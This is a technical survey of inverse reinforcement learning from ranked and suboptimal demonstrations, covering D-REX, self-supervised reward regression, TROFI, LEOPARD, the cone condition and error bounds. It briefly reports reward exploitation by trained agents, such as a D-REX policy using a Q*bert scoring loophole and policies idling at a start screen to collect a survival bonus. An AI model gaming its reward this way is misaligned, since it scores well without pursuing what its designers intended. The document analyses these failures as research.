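D-REX first clones the demonstrator from ten recorded games, or from 1,000 steps of a robot's movement. It then runs the cloned policy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and its normal action otherwise. For the games, Brown and colleagues used five levels from 2% to 100% and recorded 20 games at each, 100 in total. Recordings with less noise rank above those with more, and recordings at the same level count as equal. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

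The ranking is correct if more noise means worse performance. Suppose the clone takes the best action with probability β in every state and there are many possible actions, so that a random action is almost never the best. The expected number of mistakes in T steps is then

T · (1 − β(1 − ε))

With β = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, this gives 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at 50% noise and 1,000 at 100%. The count weights all mistakes equally, although some do much more harm than others. Still, in measurements on two robots and seven games, the average return fell nearly steadily as noise increased. The demonstrator doesn't need to be good, as long as the clone is clearly better than random behaviour.

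The program can also use the noise levels to find out which features matter. Suppose a hopping robot controlled by the clone travels 5 metres and falls once with no noise, travels 2 metres and falls three times at 50% noise, and barely moves and falls five times at 100%. The higher-ranked recordings cover more distance and contain fewer falls, so distance gets a positive weight and falls get a negative one. If every recording lasts 1,000 steps, the number of steps doesn't help to rank them, and the fit can ignore it. The learned reward therefore rises as behaviour changes from random to the demonstrator's, and D-REX assumes that further change in the same direction leads to the goal.

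This assumption can fail because noise disrupts the demonstrator's harmless and bad habits as well as the good ones. If the demonstrator always leans too far forward, the lean is most common in the recordings with the least noise, so the learned reward can favour it.

D-REX also needed some outside help. Without any noise, a cloned policy sometimes got stuck, for example by never launching the next ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level for the games was 2%. The learned reward also often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen and collected it indefinitely. The researchers therefore added four recordings per game in which the player does nothing, and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

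D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The return rose from 188 to 973 on HalfCheetah and from 1,168 to 2,072 on Hopper. The standard deviation on Hopper was 1,574, so some attempts were much worse than the average. The table shows the seven games and a control experiment in which PPO received only a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
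|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Pong, the learned reward led to a worse result than either plain imitation or the control. The demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average, the cloned policy won by 8.6, and the D-REX policy lost by 9.5. In each of the other six games, D-REX beat the control, and its lowest score was higher than the demonstrator's lowest.

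### The objection that order is not enough

D-REX knows exactly how much noise went into each recording but uses only the order of the levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information and replaces it with a false assumption. Their argument concerns three recordings with increasing noise, to which the learned reward gives returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and ask which r₂ minimises the loss. Raising r₂ makes it more probable that the middle recording beats the worst, and less probable that the best beats the middle. The loss is lowest when the two gaps are equal:

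r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

The result is the same for any noise level in the middle. Recordings with 0%, 1% and 100% noise would get the same three returns as recordings with 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a policy with 1% noise should perform almost exactly like one with none.

The proof assumes that the program can set each recording's return freely. In D-REX, however, a return is the sum of a network's scores for individual states. A recording with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one without noise, so the network could hardly give the two very different totals. In the robot tasks, D-REX also discards pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 30 percentage points. The extreme example would therefore not occur in practice, but the general criticism still holds, because nothing in the loss accounts for the possibility that performance falls slowly at first and then collapses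 as noise increases.

Chen and colleagues added noise to trained policies for five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks and measured how the scores declined as the noise increased. An S-shaped curve fitted the decline almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. The curve's position and steepness differed from task to task.

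Their own method, self-supervised reward regression, estimates this curve and then teaches the reward to reproduce it. It begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that produces both a policy and a provisional reward. The program adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy recordings with the provisional reward, and fits an S-curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward network to minimise

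(sum of rewards along the recording − σ(η))²

The curve smooths out errors in the provisional reward. AIRL learns the reward only for behaviour near its current policy, so Chen and colleagues also add noise during the AIRL stage to train the provisional reward on some clumsy behaviour.

On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the returns learned by Chen and colleagues' method had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true returns, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Their method has both a different loss and better recordings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. On Hopper, the recordings account for most of the gain. D-REX's correlation rose to 0.88 when Chen and colleagues gave it the recordings from their own noisy AIRL stage, and their regression's correlation fell to −0.05 when they trained it on recordings from a cloned policy. The Ant results better support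 the objection to the ranking loss, because regression reached 0.97 and ranking only 0.20 with the same noisy AIRL recordings.

Policies trained on the new reward also did better, with returns of 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX and about 1,100 for the average demonstration. For both methods, the researchers trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards agreed best with the true one, a choice possible only in a simulator. A real robot arm also learned a table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did and with more topspin, but a quarter of its strokes failed.

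Adding random actions to a policy has limits that fitting a curve cannot remove. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the damage depends on whether a random action falls at a critical moment, so two recordings at the same noise level can differ greatly in quality. Random actions also produce only some kinds of bad behaviour. For example, a robot hopping steadily in the wrong direction will not appear in the data at any noise level. Their follow-up method degrades the policy systematically and learns rewards that agree with the true reward about as well as before, or better.

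### Why a high score does not prove that the goal was recovered

The usual evidence for these methods is that the policy beats the demonstrator under the true reward. The control experiment for D-REX suggests that this is not strong evidence that the learned reward is close to the true one. A policy trained on a reward of 1 per step, which contains nothing about the demonstrator's goal, beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert.

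The same control can be compared with T-REX's results, since a constant reward does not depend on demonstrations and both papers trained PPO in nearly the same way. T-REX had weaker demonstrations, and the constant reward would have beaten the best of them in five of the seven games the papers share, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider it scored 5,584, well above T-REX's 3,336, which explains how T-REX could succeed there with 37% of its labels wrong. Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, provide stronger evidence for T-REX. It scored 587 and 747 in these games, while the constant reward scored 0 and 1.

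Q\*bert is the most misleading case. T-REX's policy scored by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points, and they left Q\*bert out when they calculated the average improvement. With crowd labels, a quarter of which were wrong, T-REX scored twice as much as it did with the correct ranking. Even a policy trained on the constant reward scored 20 times as much as the best demonstration. Very different rewards led to enormous scores, and the highest came from the less accurate ranking. A high score therefore depends a good deal on the game itself and is very weak evidence that the network learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

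It is also debatable whether the demonstrator wanted the policy to lure Coily off the edge. The trick is good play that no demonstration contained if the goal is to score points, but it exploits a flaw in the scoring if the goal is to play the game as its designers meant it. It counts as a success in the experiments because the true reward is defined as the score.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with curiosity. It rewarded the learner for resembling the demonstrator, for encountering events that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly (the curiosity reward), and for reaching rarely visited states. The learner saw only a tenth of a recording that ended when the player first lost a life. With all three rewards, it beat the demonstrator in all six Atari games and averaged 5.3 times the demonstrator's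 score. Without the resemblance reward, it still beat the demonstrator in five games and averaged 4.7 times the score. With only the resemblance reward, it beat the demonstrator in one game.

The demonstrations still had some influence in the version without the imitation reward, because they determine what counts as surprising. But a reward for surprise is hardly an inference about the demonstrator's intention. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their statement of limitations that their method exceeds the demonstrator partly because seeking novelty happens to raise the game score. Players who do well at Atari games see new screens. The gains were smaller on simulated robots, where a new posture is as likely to be a fall as an improvement.

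An experiment thus shows that a ranking revealed the goal only if an agent trained on the learned reward outperforms both the demonstrator and agents that the same optimiser trains with a constant reward or a reward for novelty. Tasks where surviving and exploring do not help are best for this comparison. By this standard, T-REX and D-REX recovered something about the goal in several games, but in fewer games than they beat the demonstrator in.

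### T-REX on fixed data: TROFI

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the T-REX loss but trains the policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded steps and no new play. It considers a game studio that has many recordings of players with different levels of skill but no reward function. Someone ranks a small share of the recordings, T-REX learns a reward from them, and *TROFI* uses that reward to label every step in the whole collection. It then trains a policy on the labelled steps, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The penalty limits how far the policy can surpass the data, and also how far it can move into states where the learned reward is wrong.

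Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 sets of recordings from three simulated robots. It averaged 84.8 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The same optimiser averaged 82.7 with the true reward and 36.3 with a constant reward. Cloning averaged 48.6. The constant reward did far worse than the learned one, so the ranking supplied information that the policy needed.

TROFI's advantage over the true reward depends partly on how its results were selected. For each collection, Sestini and colleagues report the result from whichever share of ranked recordings worked best. If the same share is used for all 12 collections, the average lies between 80.0 and 82.3 for any share from 5% to 100%, just below the result with the true reward. The advantage also depends on the optimiser. In two collections where TROFI did better, the program had learned to predict future reward more accurately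 from the T-REX labels than from the true ones. In one of these collections, the policy improved when the researchers only rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one. A learned reward can therefore outperform the true one because it is easier to optimise, without describing the goal better.

Ranking a small share of the recordings was usually enough. In one collection, 5% was only ten recordings. Moving a fifth of the recordings to the wrong place lowered the score on one HalfCheetah collection from 92.5 to 90.0. However, a program produced all of these rankings from the true reward, and nobody has shown that human players' recordings, ranked by designers, would work as well. The study's three-dimensional city game doesn't answer this question, because TROFI scored 34.5 there, barely above cloning at 33.8 and a constant reward at 33.1. On a set of tasks with a robotic hand, TROFI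 did far worse than cloning, but so did the optimiser with the true reward, so the problem was the optimiser.

### Rankings combined with other judgements: LEOPARD

T-REX compares demonstrations only with one another. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that this loses the information that good demonstrations are also better than most other behaviour. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown who led the work on T-REX and D-REX.) Their algorithm, LEOPARD, accepts comparisons, good demonstrations, deliberately bad ones and rankings within each group, and treats all of them as statements that some trajectories are better than others. It ranks good demonstrations above the learner's current behaviour and bad ones below it.

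For each trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that a judge would choose it from a set that contains τ and everything ranked below it:

P = exp(βR(τ)) / [ exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′)) ]

The sum runs over the lower-ranked trajectories τ′, R is the learned return, and β measures how reliable the judge is. With a single lower-ranked trajectory and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training alternates between fitting the reward, improving the policy and collecting new comparisons, so LEOPARD again needs a judge during training, a requirement T-REX had removed.

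With a mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat two other ways of combining them on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, its average return was 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the better of the two alternatives. More kinds of feedback did not always help. Good demonstrations alone gave the best results on Ant and on a lunar landing task. On HalfCheetah, replacing four of eight good demonstrations with bad ones reduced the return from 5,020 to 2,870. As with TROFI, all the feedback was synthetic and came from the true reward.

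LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above both the learner's present and future behaviour, which is a problem if the learner is supposed to surpass its demonstrator. Once the policy overtakes the demonstrations, these rankings are false and push the reward back towards the demonstrator's level. T-REX avoids this problem because it ranks poor attempts only against each other, not against attempts that nobody has made yet.

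## When comparisons settle how unseen behaviour is ranked

The comparisons may not contain enough information for the learned reward to rank new behaviour correctly. If the reward is linear in the features and the labels contain no errors, an exact condition determines whether the comparisons are sufficient. This condition depends only on feature differences, so anyone who knows the features can check it without training a policy.

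### The cone condition

Each comparison confines the weights to a half-space, w · Δ > 0, where Δ is the feature difference. Suppose a judge has made k comparisons with differences Δ₁ to Δₖ. For a new pair of trajectories, let Δ be the feature totals of the truly better one minus those of the other. Every set of weights that fits the comparisons ranks the new pair correctly exactly when

Δ = c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + … + cₖΔₖ, where no c is negative

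The sums of this kind form a *cone*, which means that stretching one of them or adding two together gives another.

The condition is sufficient because multiplying both sides by w expresses the new trajectory's advantage as a sum of the observed advantages, which are all positive. The converse follows from Farkas' lemma, a 1902 theorem about linear inequalities. If Δ lies outside the cone, a flat boundary through the origin separates the two. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, on the cone's side, gives weights that contradict none of the labels but rank the new pair wrongly. These weights may score some of the compared pairs as ties, but shifting them slightly towards the true weights breaks the ties correctly and leaves the new pair wrong.

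Suppose a walking robot's attempts are described by two features, progress and time upright, and the judge cares only about progress, so the true weights are (1, 0). Three attempts have the totals (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. Time upright is a *spurious feature* because it accompanies high return in the data but does not contribute to the true reward. Every feature difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the ranking establishes only that w₁ + w₂ is positive, and equal weights fit it as well as the true ones.

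Now compare a fast attempt, (5, 1), with a steady one, (1, 6). The fast attempt is better because it makes more progress, but equal weights give it 6 and the steady attempt 7. The difference, (4, −5), is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the three attempts leave this pair undecided. One more comparison settles it. If the judge prefers (2, 0) to (1, 2), the new difference is (1, −2), and

(4, −5) = 1 · (1, 1) + 3 · (1, −2)

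Every set of weights that fits both kinds of comparison now gives the fast attempt the higher reward. The table applies the condition to this pair and three others.

| New pair, better attempt first | Feature difference | Three attempts only | With the added comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) and (3, 3) | (97, 97) | settled | settled |
| (5, 1) and (1, 6) | (4, −5) | undecided | settled |
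| (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, −2) | undecided | settled |
| (2, 4) and (1, 1) | (1, 3) | undecided | undecided |

Distance beyond the data does not by itself cause ranking errors. The three attempts guarantee the correct ranking of an attempt with 33 times as much progress as the best of them, as long as time upright grows in proportion. But a new direction can cause an error even near the data. For example, the attempts (2, 1) and (1, 3) are within the range of the data on both features, yet equal weights rank them in the wrong order.

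The last row is unsettled even though (2, 4) beats (1, 1) on both features, because nothing in the data shows that time upright is good. The weights (1, −0.5) fit every comparison and prefer (1, 1). After the added comparison, the weight on time upright can still be anything from −1 times to ½ times the weight on progress. Comparisons can therefore settle how a particular pair is ranked long before they determine the weights. The original three attempts settle the ranking for almost none of the possible directions of a feature difference, and the added comparison raises the share to about 60%.

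No finite number of strict preferences would narrow the weight on time upright to exactly zero, but a tie would. If the judge considers (1, 0) and (1, 5) equally good, then 5w₂ = 0, and progress alone determines how every new pair is ranked.

### What the program does when the data leave a pair undecided

A training program returns a single reward even when many fit the comparisons. Training usually starts with weights near zero, and under the Bradley–Terry model each step adds positive multiples of the observed feature differences. If these differences all point along (1, 1), the two weights grow equally, so the program returns the equal weights that rank the fast attempt incorrectly.

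This split depends on the units, even when the judge's labels stay the same. If the robot's log records time upright in units a tenth the size, the three attempts become (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), and fitting produces weights in the ratio 1 to 10. The reward then depends almost entirely on time upright. With units ten times the original size, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the program happens to rank the fast attempt correctly.

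A feature that never varies in the data, such as duration when all recordings are equally long, keeps its initial weight of zero, which is right if the feature is irrelevant. A feature that rises and falls with progress receives part of the weight by default, so a spurious feature is more dangerous when it tracks progress than when it never varies.

The condition assumes the features are known and the reward is linear in them. If a neural network learns its own features, its reward can curve between and beyond the data, so agreement along a direction near the demonstrations no longer guarantees agreement farther along it.

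### Noisy labels and the covariance bound

Real judges make mistakes, and a single label then excludes no weights with certainty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how close the fitted weights ŵ come to the true weights w\* if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

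E = √[(ŵ − w\*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w\*)] ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

The matrix Σ is the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over the n comparisons and measures how much and in which directions the compared trajectories differ. If λ is zero, E² is the average squared error in the predicted advantage over the compared pairs. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those the judge saw, but the weights may still be far off. In the robot example, the true weights are (1, 0) and the fitted ones might be (½, ½). The error (−½, ½) is perpendicular to every observed difference, so it contributes nothing to E.

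On the right, d is the number of features, and a larger d requires more comparisons for the same accuracy. C is a constant, and B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. λ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable when Σ has directions with no data, but it adds the term λB², which loosens the bound.

The remaining quantity, γ, is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the most one-sided comparison that the limits on features and weights allow. If returns can differ by at most 1, γ is about 0.20. If they can differ by 5, it is about 0.007, which loosens the first part of the bound by a factor of 30. Nearly unanimous labels contain little information about the size of an advantage. For whole trajectories, Zhu and colleagues use the differences in feature totals. Returns can differ by more over many steps, so γ can become extremely small.

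A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) turns this into a limit for any new pair:

error in the predicted advantage ≤ E · √[Δᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ]

The square root measures how poorly the comparisons cover the direction Δ. Suppose the judge labels the three pairs from the robot's original attempts many times, each equally often, and λ is 0.01. The square root is then 0.7 for the difference (1, 1) and 64 for (4, −5), and the value for (4, −5) grows without limit as λ shrinks. If the judge also labels the pair with difference (1, −2) as often as each of the others, the value for (4, −5) falls to about 6 and stays there however small λ becomes.

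Doubling Δ doubles both this limit on the error and the true advantage, so, as with perfect labels, moving farther along a covered direction doesn't make the order less certain. Noisy labels can also settle pairs that perfect labels leave open. For example, the difference (1, −3) equals −⅓ · (1, 1) + 4⁄3 · (1, −2), which lies outside the cone because one coefficient is negative. But if a Bradley–Terry judge labels each observed pair often enough, it can be inferred from the proportion of contrary labels that both observed advantages equal 1. The new advantage is then −⅓ + 4⁄3 = 1. This inference is only as reliable as the model of the judge's errors.

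### Choosing a policy when coverage is uneven

A learned reward can predict the compared pairs accurately and still lead to a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four actions where the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. Maximising the fitted reward can select an action that the judge rarely saw and whose predicted reward is high only because of estimation error. In their simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error E shrank as expected, but the policy did not improve.

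Their remedy is to be pessimistic. The program collects all the weights within the error bound and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights give it:

rating = ŵ · (Φ − v) − f · √[(Φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (Φ − v)]

Φ contains the policy's expected features, f is the right-hand side of the error bound, and v is a reference point. With this rating, the loss in the four-action problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

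The reference point matters because comparisons give information only about differences between actions. Suppose a judge repeatedly compares an action with features (1, 1) to one with features (1, 0). The first feature never differs between them, so the uncertainty about (1, 1) on its own has no limit. When (1, 1) is measured relative to (1, 0), the uncertainty factor is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The comparisons then need to cover only the direction from ordinary behaviour to the best behaviour.

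A pessimistic learner can still surpass its demonstrator. Along a direction the comparisons cover, the predicted gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to distance, so a policy can move far beyond the data if the gain exceeds the penalty. Many developers of language models use a simpler safeguard and penalise any departure from the original model. Zhu and colleagues believe their analysis justifies this practice, but such a penalty also discourages departures in directions the comparisons cover well.

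If the judge is still available, the most useful pair to ask about next is the one with the largest uncertainty factor in the same formula. For the robot, this would be a pair in which one attempt makes more progress and the other stays upright longer.

### Margin and connectivity

In the simplest case of coverage, each answer has its own score and shares no features with the others. If the judge compares only A with B and C with D, more labels on those pairs can't show whether A is better than C. To rank all the answers, the comparisons have to link them into one connected network. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends this idea to rewards of any form.

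They define *connectivity* by considering two candidate rewards, f and g:

connectivity = smallest value of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (variance of f − g on test answers)

The disagreement on a pair is the difference between the advantages that f and g predict, and the smallest value is over all f and g. A connectivity of zero means that two rewards can agree on every training pair but differ at test time. For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ relative to the covariance of the test features. In the robot example, it is zero for the original three attempts. Adding the pair with difference (1, −2) raises it to about 1.06 if the two test features are independent and each has variance 1.

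The other quantity is the *margin*, the size of the true advantage. A prediction ranks a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the margin. For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · (complexity) / (k² · connectivity)

D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the reward's flexibility and usually shrinks with more data. The guarantee assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

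The researchers tested both quantities on 16 artificial items with a known reward. When they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, the program learned the order much more accurately from small samples, especially for pairs whose scores had been close. They then varied how they drew the losing answers, from nearly always the worst items to nearly always the best. Connectivity was about 4 near uniform sampling and below 0.04 at both extremes, where accuracy was poor. High connectivity did not ensure high accuracy, because it is a worst-case measure and the two rewards that are hardest to distinguish may have nothing to do with the true one.

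Multiplying the true reward by a large factor increases the margins but reduces connectivity, because the winners then come almost entirely from a few top items. Choosing the losing answers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

In a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on the internal representations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four preference datasets and tested every reward on the same answers from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The test labels came from another reward model.

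| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but beat the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback gave the best result, with a larger margin and less connectivity than SHP, but it also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

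Four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory quantities, and one pair contradicts the expected order. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. The margins are also computed from learned rewards, because the true rewards are unknown. Training and test pairs from the same distribution should have a connectivity of 1, but the measured value for UltraFeedback is about 0.0009. The estimate evidently depends a lot on sampling or normalisation, so it is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of coverage.

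### True comparisons that teach the wrong action

The Bradley–Terry model can identify the wrong action as best even when every comparison is correct. Kim and colleagues prove this with a single choice among three actions. The true reward is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ and a₃. A good demonstrator always takes a₁, and a bad one always takes a₃. Two mixed demonstrators take a₁ with a small probability ρ and a₂ otherwise. The judge prefers the good demonstrator and both mixed ones to the bad one.

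The program has to choose non-negative rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ that sum to 1. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), it maximises

2 log σ(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃) + log σ(r₁ − r₃)

Any reward for a₃ lowers every term, so r₃ is zero. The program then divides the total between a₁ and a₂. Raising r₂ helps with two comparisons and raising r₁ helps mainly with one, so for small ρ the whole reward goes to a₂. A policy that optimises this learned reward never takes a₁ and earns no true reward.

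The cone condition shows this problem in advance. Preferring a₁ to a₂ corresponds to the difference (1, −1, 0), and the opposite preference to (−1, 1, 0). The observed differences are (1, 0, −1) and (ρ, 1 − ρ, −1). Any non-negative combination of these has a negative third entry unless all its coefficients are zero, so neither preference can be obtained this way. The comparisons therefore leave the order of a₁ and a₂ open, and the learned order depends on the number of comparisons of each kind.

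The judge never compared the good demonstrator with the mixed ones. One such comparison adds the term log σ((1 − ρ)(r₁ − r₂)), which favours a₁. The table gives the rewards that maximise the likelihood for ρ = 0.01.

| Comparisons | Learned rewards for a₁, a₂, a₃ |
|---|---|
| The original three | 0, 1, 0 |
| The original three without one of the mixed demonstrators | 0.52, 0.48, 0 |
| The original three, plus good over one mixed demonstrator | 0.89, 0.11, 0 |
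| The original three, plus good over both mixed demonstrators | 1, 0, 0 |

Adding one of the missing comparisons is enough to rank a₁ first, and adding two recovers the true reward exactly. Removing a duplicate demonstrator also corrects the order, but only by a small margin. The original result is therefore an argument against using incomplete comparisons, particularly when some kinds of demonstrator outnumber others. It is a weaker argument against learning from a complete ranking, as T-REX does, because a complete ranking would include the missing pairs.

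Checking the learned reward against the training labels would also have raised suspicion here. The reward gives a₁ and a₃ the same score, so it predicts that the judge is equally likely to prefer the good demonstrator or the bad one, but the judge preferred the good one.

### Using bounds on each demonstrator's loss

Kim and colleagues propose replacing comparisons with limits of the kind that Poiani and colleagues use, but without requiring an optimal expert. Demonstrator k loses at most εₖ relative to the best possible policy, and the method keeps every reward R that satisfies, for each demonstrator,

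(best achievable return under R) − (return of demonstrator k under R) ≤ εₖ

They require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, so that the limits have a fixed scale. Unlike a comparison, which relates two recorded attempts, a limit relates the demonstrator to every possible policy, including those nobody has recorded.

In the three-action example, the method receives a limit of 0 for the good demonstrator, which is equivalent to the constraint that a₁ is at least as good as a₂ and a₃. The other limits are too loose to exclude anything more. The method therefore succeeds there because it has better information than the ranking program had.

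The method is more interesting when no demonstrator is close to optimal. The coverage theorem states when the rewards that satisfy all the limits are good enough. Take any wrong reward R̃, one under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward R′ and a demonstrator k with two properties:

- Changing R′ to R̃ raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's.
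- Under R′, the demonstrator's loss is already within δ of the limit εₖ.

The demonstrator's loss under R̃ is the sum of three parts: the optimal policy's loss, which exceeds δ; the change in the gap between the optimal policy and the demonstrator, which is positive; and the demonstrator's loss under R′, which is at least εₖ − δ. The total exceeds εₖ, so the method rejects R̃. If some demonstrator rules out every wrong reward in this way, the optimal policy loses at most δ under every remaining reward.

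Several rewards usually remain, including the constant reward, which fits any limits. The method chooses the reward that scores the demonstrators highest relative to a baseline policy known to be worse. This is a kind of comparison, similar to D-REX's comparison of a cloned policy with random behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that transport the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and behaved as if the others did not exist. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. They measured how much the optimal policy lost under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method. With maximum entropy it fell only from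 0.564 to 0.550, because the extra demonstrators repeated the same mistakes.

When each successive demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy. The researchers left out ranking methods because they did worse and need the demonstrators to be ranked. Demonstrators who each know a single portal have no clear ranking, so the experiment by design favours methods based on limits over those based on rankings.

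A second experiment used arithmetic questions that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, and checked how often it preferred the correct answer to one with a single wrong tool. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

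No demonstrator could correctly answer a question that needed several tools, so the model had to combine partial skills to recognise a complete answer. In terms of the cone, the improvement from "unknown" to a fully correct answer is roughly the sum of improvements that different demonstrators show separately. A 75% success rate is still modest for such simple errors.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the limits. They exclude the true reward if they are too strict and very little if they are too loose. The coverage theorem also needs some of them to be accurate to within δ. Both experiments used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including one who knew all 20 portals, so the method can tolerate some imprecision in practice. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring that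 performance requires independent evidence about what the person wants.

Comparisons can supply part of this evidence if the judge can estimate how much better one demonstrator is than another. Kim and colleagues show how to add a statement that one demonstrator beats another by at least a given amount. If A beats B by at least 0.2 and B beats C by at least 0.1, the values of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under every reward that fits these statements, which rules out a constant reward.

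## How accurate the reward must be for a policy to beat the demonstrator

A learned reward rarely matches the true one exactly, but a policy trained on it can still outperform the demonstrator if the error is small enough. In the paper that introduced D-REX, Brown and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees this (Theorem 1). The condition allows larger errors the further the demonstrator is from optimal.

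### The condition and its proof

Let J be a policy's expected return under the true reward. The learned reward is linear, w · φ(s), with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Its error in state s, written ε(s), is the true reward minus the learned one. The learner's policy beats the average demonstration if

J(optimal) − J(demonstrator) > ‖Φ(optimal) − Φ(learner)‖∞ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is how far the demonstrations' average return falls below that of the best possible policy. On the right, Φ contains a policy's expected feature totals, with later steps discounted. The first term is the largest difference in any one feature total between the optimal policy and the learner's policy. In the second term, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest reward error in any state, ignoring sign. Dividing by 1 − γ converts this error per step into an error in return,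 because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

The proof limits the learner's own shortfall. If the true reward is w · φ(s) + ε(s), that shortfall is

w · (Φ(optimal) − Φ(learner)) + (errors on the optimal policy's path) − (errors on the learner's path)

The first part cannot exceed the largest feature gap, because the absolute weights sum to at most 1. Each sum of errors lies between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and +‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), so the two sums differ by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than the sum of these two limits, the learner outperforms the demonstrator. The same argument applies to the best demonstration if its return replaces the average. It also applies when the demonstrator and the learner have different actions or physics, as long as they share states.

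### How much error is too much

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.01 in every state, the error term is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2 units of return. If it is off by 0.5 in one state and exactly right everywhere else, the term is 2 × 0.5 × 100 = 100. The demonstrator would then have to fall short of the optimal return by more than 100, which is impossible, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

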